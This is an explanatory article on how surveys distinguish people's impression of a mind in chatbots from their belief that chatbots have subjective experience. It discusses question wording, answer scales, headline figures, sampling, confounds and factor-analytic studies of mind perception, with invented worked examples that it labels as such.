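# Survey methods for separating the impression of a mind from belief in experience in chatbots

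## What the surveys are trying to tell apart

Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction use surveys to find out how far people see minds in chatbots. One difficulty in nearly all of this work is that a person's impression of a chatbot can differ from what they believe about it. A woman can say that a chatbot seems to care about her and, a minute later, deny that it feels anything, without contradicting herself. Her first remark describes how the conversation struck her, and her denial states what she believes about the machine. If a questionnaire offers her only a single scale from 0 to 10 for how much the chatbot "has feelings", she has to combine the two in one number, and readers of the results can't separate them.

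Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users who had already reported perceiving empathy from a chatbot. Most of them considered caring and emotional resonance essential to human empathy and thought that chatbots had neither. They still told the chatbot highly sensitive things, because it seemed to understand their situation and it helped. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, and interviewed 30. They found users who were deeply attached to the chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Neither sample was a cross-section of chatbot users, so the results show that people can perceive empathy from a chatbot or become attached to it while denying that it cares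 or is sentient, but they give little indication of how common this is.

Users' own words can leave it unclear what they believe about a chatbot. One man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion apps, explains that he and his companion both know she is virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". A user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, while knowing that it "was not real". The user may have meant that there was no human at the other end, no body, or no feelings. Someone can be sure that no human is typing without having a settled view about whether the chatbot has feelings.

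### ELIZA and Claude

The puzzle dates back to the first chatbots. In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules and, in its best-known role, imitated a psychotherapist. It often repeated the user's sentence with the pronouns switched. When a young woman typed "My boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here."

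Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA. According to his accounts, which the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects, she asked to try the program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote in 1967. By 1976 he was writing that short exposures to such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. But delusion is a matter of belief, and the anecdote doesn't show what she believed. She may have felt that someone was listening. She may also have not wanted her boss to read what she typed. Unlike her, some other early users were wrong about what they were talking to. Smithsonian magazine quotes Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

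The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins went much further in May 2026, in essays for the magazine *UnHerd* about Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He had given Claude the manuscript of his novel, and *Dawkins’s leap of faith* (Hoskin) reports that Claude's reading impressed him so much that he typed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He also argued that the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine gets through, the stronger one's conviction should be that it is conscious. His friend and fellow biologist Jerry Coyne reprinted and disputed this rule in *Dawkins* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Coyne answered that consciousness requires sensations such as pain or joy, which a program surely lacks, but he conceded that it is hard to know, even with other people.

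But Dawkins was never certain, as the philosophers Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss point out in an essay on ScienceAlert. They quote his admission that when he suspected Claude was not conscious, he kept it to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. His impression of a mind persisted even while he doubted it. When Hoskin asked him in November whether he still believed Claude was conscious, he said "I don't know". A survey that asked him in May and again in November might well have recorded a lower rating of belief the second time, but it would not have shown whether Claude had come to seem any less like someone.

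### Definitions

A being has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that being, meaning that it has a point of view from which it feels or perceives things. Koplin and Moss contrast a person reading this line, who sees black letters on a white background, with a camera pointed at the same page, which does not see them. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) illustrates the difference with a white wall, which someone may see without finding it pleasant or unpleasant.

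People who call a chatbot "conscious" may mean that it gives the impression of a mind or that they believe it has experiences, so it helps to check a questionnaire's exact wording. Some researchers include a definition in the question. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), where the respondents are language models, the item on consciousness specifies a capacity for phenomenal (subjective) experiences, and a separate item on sentience specifies pleasure and pain.

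An impression of mind is the sense, during or just after an encounter, of dealing with someone who thinks or feels. A belief about experience is a person's considered view on whether a being has subjective experience. Researchers use the term "mind perception" for people's ratings of another being's mental capacities, and these ratings may reflect an impression, a belief or both.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, draws a closely related distinction between "ironic" and "unironic" attributions of mind. An attribution is ironic when a person makes it the way readers attribute minds to characters in a novel, and unironic when the person would sincerely endorse it if prompted to reflect. Shevlin adds that many users of companion apps may not know how seriously to take their own words. Answering a survey question may lead these users to form a belief for the first time.

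A behavioural cue is an observable feature, such as saying "I feel" or flinching, that may prompt people to see a mind. Evidence of experience is an observation that is more likely if the being has experiences than if it has none. A doll that cries when a child squeezes it gives a strong cue but no evidence, because the recording would play whether or not the doll had experiences. Philosophers disagree about which behaviours count as evidence of experience, and in which beings.

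### From a cue to a number

Suppose a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful." The words work as a cue and give the user an impression. That impression, together with her general views about machines, feeds a belief. Then a researcher puts a question to her, and its wording and her habits in answering questions shape what she reports. As a rough equation:

rating = a × impression + b × belief + answering habits + error

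The weights a and b represent how strongly answers to the question reflect the impression and the belief. Error covers slips and random noise, which roughly cancel out across a large group. Answering habits may not cancel out, because they can shift a whole group's answers in one direction. Some people choose high numbers on every scale. Peters suggests that others say a chatbot is conscious because that seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to a community of fans. He distinguishes ten attitudes that a person who says "ChatGPT is conscious" could have, and in five of them the speaker does not believe it.

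In an imaginary example, Group A consists of devoted users of a companion app who are fairly sure that software feels nothing. Group B consists of people who have barely used a chatbot but think that advanced computers may well have feelings. The numbers below are invented, every scale runs from 0 to 10, and answering habits and error are assumed to be zero.

| | Impression | Belief | Rating on a mixed question (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Rating on "It seemed to have feelings" (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | Rating on "I believe it has feelings" (a = 0.2, b = 0.8) |
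|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Group B | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Both groups average 5 on the mixed question, even though they differ by four points in their belief that chatbots have feelings. A newspaper would wrongly report that they see the same amount of feeling in chatbots. A third group, with an impression of 4 and a belief of 2, could also average 5 if its members added two points out of politeness.

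The equation is a simplification because it treats everyone as responding alike, which is doubtful. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, describe a survey of South Korean adults in which the same cue raised some respondents' ratings of a chatbot's consciousness and lowered others'.

### How an impression becomes a reason

An impression that a chatbot has a mind can be a reason to believe that it has experiences, so impression and belief are not separate quantities. People infer another person's pain from what that person says and does, because they cannot observe it directly. Peters argues that a first-time user who knows little about AI may reasonably conclude that a fluent chatbot is conscious, as long as she revises that view when she gets better information. Dawkins's rule makes the same inference a policy.

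A second equation describes this: belief = c × impression + general views about machines. The new weight, c, is how much the impression contributes to a person's belief. It was large for Dawkins in May, and it is close to zero for someone who finds a chatbot touching but remains just as sure that software feels nothing.

Belief, in turn, may only weakly influence the impression of a mind. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, takes up a suggestion by the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the feeling of talking with a conscious partner may resemble a stubborn illusion, which remains even for someone who rationally rejects it. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, similarly hypothesizes that people's in-the-moment responses will follow a system's signals, such as fluent speech and well-timed replies, whatever they believe about the system. If she is right, a lesson in how chatbots work could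 change what people believe without changing their impression.

Even in a well-run experiment, a researcher who sees only that ratings rose cannot tell whether anyone's belief changed. Suppose impression and belief each have a weight of 0.5 in the rating (a = b = 0.5), and a warmer chatbot raises the average impression by 2 points. If impression has no effect on belief (c = 0), the rating rises by 1 point. If each point of impression raises belief by 0.4 points (c = 0.4), belief rises by 0.8 points and the rating rises by 1.4.

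### Separate questions, controlled changes

The obvious remedy is to ask about the impression and the belief separately. In the table, Group A scores higher on the "seemed" question and Group B scores higher on the "believe" question, a difference that the mixed question hid. Anyone who knew the weights could solve the two equations for Group A and recover the 8 and the 2. Real researchers never know the weights, but they can word one question to depend mostly on the encounter and another to depend mostly on considered belief, then check whether the answers differ. People do seem able to report both. Companion users in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) told interviewers that they knew an algorithm was at work and were still moved to tears. The weakness is that one answer can influence the next, because someone who has just said that the chatbot seemed sad may feel some pressure to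 be consistent.

The other remedy is to vary one influence and hold the rest fixed. A researcher might show everyone the same conversation, except that in one version the chatbot adds "I feel sad about that", or might keep the conversation the same and change the description of the machine. The researcher randomly assigns each person to one version. In a large enough sample, the two groups will then have, on average, the same prior views about machines and the same tendency to choose high numbers, so subtracting one group's average answer from the other's leaves the effect of the version.

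Random assignment deals with differences between people, but not with unintended differences between the versions. If the sad chatbot also writes longer and warmer replies, length and warmth are confounds, meaning that they change together with the factor under study, so any of them could have caused the result. Kang and Kim describe this problem in their own study, in which nine language models rated the consciousness of ten film characters, among them HAL 9000 and WALL-E. The models largely agreed on the order, but the characters differ in body, emotional expression, autonomy, language, memory and role in the story, so the ranking cannot show which of these mattered. Kang and Kim say that isolating one would take specially written profiles.

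Demand effects are a different problem: respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher expects. A person who reads a transcript full of "I feel" and is then asked about feelings can easily guess, and random assignment won't help if one version makes the expected answer more obvious than the other. Cao and colleagues tried to limit such guessing by advertising a study of empathy in chatbots and keeping every mention of privacy, their real interest, out of the recruitment materials. That was a sensible way to protect the answers about privacy, but it could do little for the answers about empathy, which the advertisements had mentioned.

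### Whether a chatbot is conscious and whether people think so

Even a survey that avoided all of these problems would still measure only people's opinions. Kang and Kim distinguish the ontological question of whether a system has experience from the attributional question of whether, and on what basis, people ascribe experience to it. The answers can differ because the cues that sway human judgement may not track whatever gives rise to experience. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of opinion, but the respondents would still be judging from the same sort of outward signs.

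Researchers can't check survey responses about chatbot experience against an established answer. Comșa argues that the question of whether AI is conscious is intractable for now, since scientists have no generally accepted theory of consciousness even for humans, but that researchers can use existing methods to study what people perceive in AI.

Asking the chatbot doesn't get around this. Developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of reports of experience, and then steer what the systems say about themselves. In March 2026, Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, and it said no. Claude told Dawkins that it did not know, and Koplin and Moss note that Claude's designers instruct it to treat the matter as open. Comșa also accepts the main objection to her own programme, that if a chatbot did have experiences, they would not depend on what anyone thought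 about it, so it could suffer even if every survey respondent said it felt nothing.

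## Direct questions and how the answer scale shapes the result

The simplest way to find out whether people believe that chatbots have experiences is to ask them. Several teams have done so, and their figures range from 5% to 74%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the percentages count rather than differences in opinion. The American surveys agree fairly well when one counts the same thing in each.

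The highest figures come from rating scales. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience. A year later, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked a new sample the same question in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). A Polish replication, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used the same scale. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, reported by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), let people answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked for a probability. In its Global Dialogues surveys, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people around the world about their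 own encounters with AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Question and possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US residents, July 2023 | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences") | 67% above 1; mean 25.6 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults, July and August 2024 | The same | 57% above 1; median 6; mean 21.5 |
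| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 members of a Polish online panel | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience, from 1 to 100 | 74% above 1 |
| Anthis and colleagues | 1,169 US adults, April and May 2023 | Whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient: yes, no or not sure | 18.8% yes; 42.2% no; 39.0% not sure |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 368 US adults, May 2024 | The probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists in 2024, from 0% to 100% | Median 5%; mean 16.3% |
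| CIP | Thousands of people in more than 70 countries | Whether they had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% had |

### Two thirds above the bottom of the scale

The 67% are all the respondents who chose 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 100. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two thirds of those surveyed thought AI tools had some degree of consciousness. Colombatto added that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science went further with the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, although the sample was US residents, not ChatGPT users.

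A rating of 2 was one step from "clearly does not" (1) and 98 steps from "clearly has" (100). Someone could choose 2 or higher because they think ChatGPT feels nothing but wouldn't call this clear, or because they dislike the ends of scales. In the 2024 survey, 57% chose 2 or higher, but half of the whole sample chose 6 or lower. The mean was much higher than 6 because a minority gave high ratings.

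It is also unclear what a rating of 6 means. The word "clearly" at both ends suggests that the scale measures certainty, so a 6 would mean "almost certainly not conscious". But in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, Colombatto speaks of people who attribute "a little bit of consciousness", which treats the scale as a measure of amount. A respondent who is sure that ChatGPT has faint experience and one who sees a small chance that its experience is as rich as a person's could both reasonably choose 6. Peters notes that researchers have not systematically investigated which mental states such attributions express.

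It is safest to say only that the 67% did not rule out consciousness. In the AIMS survey, 57.8% similarly left the possibility open, answering "yes" or "not sure". At least a quarter of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents gave a probability of zero and at least half gave 5% or more, so between 50% and 75% saw some chance. All four American samples are therefore compatible with around 60% of respondents not ruling out consciousness.

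Far fewer people positively believe it. In the AIMS survey, 18.8% said "yes". At most a quarter of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents gave a probability above 25%, so at most a quarter can have thought it more likely than not. Both questions were about any AI system, which should make "yes" easier to say, because one sentient machine in a laboratory would be enough even if no chatbot were sentient. Colombatto and Fleming have published their data on ChatGPT, so anyone can recount the answers with a cut-off of 50 instead of 1.

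The 5% at the other end of the range is the median probability that respondents gave, not the share of Americans who think AI is conscious. AI researchers who answered the same question had a median of 1% and a mean of 12.5%, so a minority with high estimates pulled up their average too.

CIP's 36.3% differs from all of these because it concerns an impression. A woman who once felt that ChatGPT understood her divorce, but who has always thought of it as a text predictor, would be counted in the 36.3%. The question also joins two different events with "or", so nobody can tell how many respondents meant only that they had felt understood. Because the question covers a person's whole past, the figure would tend to rise as people use chatbots for longer, even if the conversations became no more convincing. The 36.3% can't on its own support the sentence CIP uses to introduce its results, "People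 are starting to believe that AI is conscious."

### One set of beliefs, three headlines

Suppose 100 people hold the following views about whether a chatbot has subjective experience. On the 1 to 100 scale, they mark the probability they assign to this, or 1 if that probability is zero. On the three-option question, they answer "yes" if the probability is above 50%, "no" if it is zero, and "not sure" otherwise.

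| Number of people | Probability | Rating from 1 to 100 | Yes, no or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 1 | No |
| 25 | 5% | 5 | Not sure |
| 17 | 20% | 20 | Not sure |
| 10 | 60% | 60 | Yes |
| 8 | 70% | 70 | Yes |

The rating scale produces the headline "60% attribute some consciousness to chatbot". The three-option question produces "Fewer than one in five believe chatbot is conscious", since 18 of the 100 people say yes, 40 say no and 42 are not sure. On the probability question, the median answer is 5% and the mean is (25 × 5 + 17 × 20 + 10 × 60 + 8 × 70) / 100, or about 16%. The 18 people with the highest estimates account for 71% of that mean.

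These results are close to the real ones from the 2024 ChatGPT survey, the AIMS survey and the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, so the three surveys need not contradict each other. The match doesn't prove that Americans hold this particular mix of views.

The example depends on a guess about how people turn a probability into a word. If the 25 people at 5% said "no" instead of "not sure", which would be natural, 65% would reject the idea. An editor could then describe the same 100 people with the headline "Most people open to chatbot consciousness" or "Two thirds say chatbot is not conscious".

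### Definitions

Anthis and colleagues told respondents that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", and repeated this on every page where the word appeared. Dreksler and colleagues instead asked about subjective experience, which they defined to include perceiving as well as feeling. A respondent who thinks a robot with cameras sees its surroundings but never enjoys or minds anything should answer the two surveys differently.

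Dreksler and colleagues warn that a definition that stresses pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical. Results from the 2024 ChatGPT survey weakly support this. Participants gave consciousness an average rating of 21.5, but gave ten states such as happiness, fear and pleasure an average of only 12.3. The comparison is loose because the ten states included guilt and resentment, which someone might deny to a dog while being sure that it feels pain.

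If a question leaves out the definition, the answers partly reflect what each person takes the word to mean. Live Science reports Colombatto and Fleming's conclusion that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. People also interpret "AI" differently. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains, so someone who answers "yes" in that survey may not be thinking of ChatGPT at all.

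### "Not sure" and "never"

In the survey by Anthis and colleagues, 18.8% of respondents answered "yes" and 39% answered "not sure". Without the "not sure" option, "yes" would have risen to about 31% if the unsure respondents had split in the same proportions as everyone else, and it could have been anywhere from 18.8% to 57.8% depending on how they split. A 1 to 100 scale has no "not sure" option, so unsure respondents count as attributing some consciousness to the machine unless they choose 1. A probability question has a similar weakness, since a person may write 50% to mean either an even chance or "no idea".

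Dreksler and colleagues' forecasting questions are a clearer case of a missing answer. They gave one part of the sample fixed years and asked for probabilities, and the public's median rose from 5% for 2024 to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. They gave the other part fixed probabilities and asked for years, with no option to answer "never". The median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

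In a separate question, at least half of the public put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 25% or more. That caps their probability that it ever will at 75%, so they couldn't consistently name a year when the probability would reach 90%, but the form required one. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a "never" option may have made these forecasts too early and less reliable.

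### Agreement, inattention and order

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. CIP asked people whether they agreed that they would always perceive AI as "a well-oiled machine" and did not believe in its consciousness. Between 93% and 100% agreed in Arabic-speaking regions, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe.

CIP interprets this as a cultural divide, and a gap of more than 70 points is hard to explain away entirely. But agreement bias would exaggerate scepticism here, and people in some regions may agree more readily than people in others. The comparison assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the question measures the same thing in every group. A simple check would be to give a random half of the respondents in each region the opposite statement. If 95% of one half agreed that AI is only a machine and 60% of the other half agreed that it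 is conscious, many of them would be agreeing out of habit.

Careless answers can also distort an average. When most attentive respondents answer near the bottom of a scale, anyone who clicks at random near the middle raises the mean. In 2023 the AIMS survey recorded a mean of 32 out of 100 for large language models "having feelings", far above the 12.3 for feelings in the 2024 ChatGPT survey. The surveys differ in wording, samples and screening. Anthis and colleagues used one attention check, while Colombatto and colleagues tested attention repeatedly during a task and dropped 82 of 500 people for doing badly.

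Earlier questions may affect later ones. The 2024 respondents rated ChatGPT and also did a quiz on the populations of countries, with advice that they believed came from ChatGPT but that really came from earlier participants. Colombatto and colleagues randomised the order of the two tasks. Consciousness ratings averaged 24.2 among people who did the quiz first and 18.7 among people who rated ChatGPT first. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence for it, so it may be chance. If it is real, giving forty short answers about countries raised the average by more than it fell between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

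Researchers can't remove order effects, but they can spread them out or put the most important question first. Dreksler and colleagues shuffled the order of the main blocks of their survey. Colombatto and colleagues asked about consciousness before the twenty other mental states, so that respondents wouldn't feel bound to deny that ChatGPT is conscious after denying that it feels guilt, hope and passion.

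### Whether belief is growing

Comșa cites the majority result for ChatGPT and the AIMS figure of about 20% among signs that the public is increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to current technology. But each figure comes from a single point in time, and researchers can only show an increase by asking the same question more than once.

Answers to the AIMS question on sentience did not change significantly between late 2021 and spring 2023, although ChatGPT came out in between. The average rating for AIs "having feelings" rose from 33.7 to 36.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. But ratings on a set of 0 to 10 scales, with items such as whether the average robot has consciousness, did not change significantly. The abstract of the AIMS paper reports that mind perception increased, which is true only of the items on the 0 to 100 scale.

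The share of respondents who rated ChatGPT above the bottom of the scale fell from 67% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. The 2023 respondents took no quiz, so the fairest comparison is with the 2024 respondents who gave their ratings before the quiz. Their mean was nearly seven points lower than the 2023 mean. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the fall reflects a difference between the two samples, and one survey in each year is not enough to rule that out. Either way, the results are poor evidence that ratings are rising.

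These surveys are now old and record what people thought of the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who have heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Many who were "not sure" in 2023 may have formed an opinion since. In its chapter on what Americans think AI is, Pew covers awareness, use and associations but includes no question on whether AI has experiences.

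The closest recent poll is Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). In May they surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, about a quarter of the adults they screened. None of their 80 questions is about whether AI is conscious or feels anything. The nearest is the statement that AI "cares about my well-being"; 36% agreed and 35% disagreed. Like the people Cao and colleagues interviewed, some of those who agreed may be describing only how the chatbot treats them. Every statement in that part of the questionnaire was also favourable to AI, or at least credited it with some ability, so agreement bias could push all the answers in the same direction.

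### Why frequent users might see more consciousness

Colombatto and Fleming found in 2023 that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Imprint reports that the researchers had expected the opposite. That expectation was reasonable, since heavy users see a chatbot's mistakes every day and might be the hardest to impress.

In the 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" such as the companion app Replika. Respondents reported their use of each on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day. With the other two kinds of use held constant, each extra step of social AI use went with a consciousness rating 4.5 points higher, or more than 30 points across the whole scale. For general chatbots the estimated increase was 0.3 points per step, and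 the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 1.6. The 2023 result may therefore have come from companion-app users who also used ChatGPT a lot.

Rainie and Husser's poll shows a similar pattern for "cares about my well-being". Among daily chatbot users, 53% agreed, compared with 12% of those who used chatbots a few times a year, although the second group had only about 80 people. Daily users were also far more likely to say they often felt better after using AI, but no more likely to say they often or sometimes felt worse, which suggests that they don't just give higher answers to everything.

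The most common explanation is **exposure**, the idea that talking to a chatbot makes it seem more like someone and that this impression strengthens the belief that it has experiences. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which people attributed greater mental capacities to ChatGPT after reading as few as three of its answers. The effect of quiz order, if it is real, would also support this explanation. But both effects occur within a single session, so they don't show what people think a month later.

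In **self-selection**, belief influences use instead of the reverse. People who already suspect that a chatbot has feelings may be more inclined to befriend one, and those who conclude that it has none may stop using it. Suppose 100 people try a companion app and 20 of them think it may have feelings. If 15 of those 20 keep using it, but only 20 of the other 80 do, then 43% of users and 8% of those who quit will think it may have feelings, even though nobody has changed their mind.

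**A third cause**, most obviously loneliness, could produce both the use and the attribution. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* lists unmet social needs among the likely reasons why people see consciousness in chatbots. But to explain the link with use, loneliness would also have to be related to use. In Rainie and Husser's sample, the least sociable people were more likely than the most sociable to agree that AI cares about them (46% against 30%), but not more likely to use chatbots daily (32% against 34%). So low sociability, at least as this poll measured it, doesn't explain why frequent users agree more.

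Age explains more of the gap between frequent and infrequent users. Of the respondents under 45, 41% used chatbots daily and 45% agreed that AI cares about them, compared with 26% and 19% of older respondents. About three quarters of the daily users were under 45, compared with about four in ten of the least frequent users. If only age group affected agreement, about 39% of daily users and 30% of the least frequent users would agree. Age group would then account for about 9 points of the 41-point gap. The rest must come from exposure, self-selection and other shared causes, and a single survey can't separate their effects.

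Following the same people over time would help separate self-selection from exposure. If researchers measured belief before anyone in the sample had tried a companion app, self-selection would show up as higher ratings among the people who later signed up, and exposure as a rise after they started. Some third causes would remain a problem. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to download the app and also change how she sees it.

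Random assignment deals with self-selection. Researchers could recruit people who have never used a companion app and have half of them use one for four weeks while the other half use a quiz app. If the average rating on the 1 to 100 scale rose from 15 to 22 in the first group and from 15 to 16 in the second, the companion app would have added 6 points. That would explain only a fifth of a 30-point gap between the heaviest users and people who have never tried such an app, though years of use might have a larger effect than four weeks. The researchers would have to include everyone they had assigned in the averages, even those who gave up after two days. Otherwise, self-selection would return because people who quit after finding no sign of a mind in the app would be left out.

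They would also have to ask about impression and belief separately, since a 6-point rise on a single scale could come from either.

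## Rating many mental capacities and looking for separate dimensions

Psychologists who study mind perception usually ask about a whole list of capacities, such as feeling pain, remembering things and making plans, rather than relying on one question about consciousness. They then use statistics to find out which capacities go together in people's answers. One of the resulting groups is often called "experience". The experience score separates feeling from thinking, but people can have both impressions and beliefs about either, so a chatbot's score doesn't by itself show how far people believe that it has experiences.

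### From ratings to dimensions

A researcher chooses some beings and some capacities, asks people to rate the beings on each capacity, and calculates how closely the ratings of each pair of capacities correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such tendency. Factor analysis then looks for a few dimensions that account for all the correlations. Suppose people give these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10:

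| | Pain | Fear | Planning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Dog | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Chatbot | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Stapler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pain and fear correlate almost perfectly, and planning and memory correlate at .97, but correlations across the two pairs are only .34 to .43. Two dimensions can therefore replace the four columns and still account for about 99% of the variation. A capacity's "loading" is how strongly it is associated with a dimension. Pain and fear would load heavily on one dimension, and planning and memory on the other. The researcher might name these dimensions "feeling" and "thinking", but the names are the researcher's interpretation, because the calculation produces only numbers.

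The computer doesn't arrive at feeling and thinking straight away. It first extracts the dimension that accounts for the most variation, which in this table is roughly "how much mind overall", with the adult at the top and the stapler at the bottom. That accounts for 69%. The next dimension, which contrasts the dog with the chatbot, accounts for 30%. Researchers then usually "rotate" the dimensions, meaning that they describe the same pattern from a different angle so that each capacity goes mainly with one dimension. After rotation, feeling and thinking account for about half of the variation each. (Several of the studies below used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that works in much the same way.)

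### Comparing beings and comparing capacities

Gray, Gray and Wegner ran the best-known study of this kind, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Visitors to their website compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities. People who chose the pain survey, for example, judged which character in each of the 78 possible pairs was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to calculate each character's average on each capacity, then correlated the capacities across the characters.

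"Dimensions of Mind Perception" (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found two dimensions in people's ratings of the mental capacities of various characters. Hunger, fear and pain had the highest loadings on the dimension named "experience", and self-control, morality and memory had the highest on "agency". God scored high on agency and low on experience.

Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%. Those percentages seem to describe the dimensions before rotation, when the first is close to a measure of how much mind something has overall. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* lists the loadings after rotation, and adding up their squares gives about 48% of the variation for each dimension.

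The experience score may not be a good measure of belief in subjective experience. One of the 18 capacities on the same list was consciousness, which the survey explained as "having experiences and being aware of things". It loaded almost equally on experience (.71) and agency (.69), whereas hunger loaded .97 on experience and .15 on agency. A high experience score therefore means that people rated a character much like beings that feel hunger, fear and pain.

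Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the design reveals how people sort beings, which may differ from how they think mental capacities fit together. Ratings of hunger and joy could correlate across babies, dogs and robots just because people think animals have both, even if nobody sees the two as similar. So the researchers had each person rate a single being on 40 capacities. In their first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot. They chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, which makes the ratings informative. If the people who credit a robot with pride also tend to credit it with guilt, they probably see the two capacities as related.

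This time three dimensions emerged. "Body" included hunger, pain and fear, "heart" included embarrassment, pride and guilt, and "mind" included remembering, recognising someone and seeing. The same three appeared in three further studies, one of which used 21 entities ranging from a stapler to an adult human. When Weisman and colleagues went back to comparing pairs of characters, they found experience and agency again, even with all 40 capacities. The difference therefore came mainly from the task rather than the longer list.

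Subjective experience, which covers perceiving as well as feeling, spans all three dimensions. Pain belongs to body, embarrassment to heart and seeing to mind. Respondents also agreed quite strongly that robots can see things and sense temperatures. Some may have thought that there is something it is like for a robot to see a red ball, while others may have meant only that it has a working camera, and both groups would choose a high number.

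### Choosing the number of dimensions

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, tried to settle the number of dimensions with longer lists of capacities and better statistics. A common rule is to keep every dimension that accounts for more variation than a single capacity would on its own. With a long list, this rule keeps too many, because even unrelated ratings correlate a little by chance. Malle preferred parallel analysis, in which a computer repeatedly shuffles the ratings to remove any real connection between capacities, then measures the size of the dimensions that remain. The researcher keeps only the dimensions in the original ratings that are at least as large as those in the shuffled ones.

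In one of Malle's studies, with 100 people, the older rules of thumb gave between 6 and 13 dimensions, while parallel analysis gave 3 or 4. Across his studies, Malle mostly found three: affect (pain, anger, joy), moral and mental regulation (having values, deliberating, planning) and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, communicating). But when he asked which capacities people would want a robot to have, parallel analysis again gave three dimensions, and he couldn't make sense of them. He settled on five, with positive and negative feelings separate, which was reasonable but a matter of judgement.

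The dimensions also depend on which beings people rate. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025), American adults rated infants and children of different ages, and their ratings separated social connection, such as love and humour, from negative feelings, such as distress. Neither group has an obvious counterpart in the earlier studies. So there is probably no single correct number of dimensions. The number depends on which beings people rate, which capacities are on the list and whether the question is about what a being can do or what it should be able to do.

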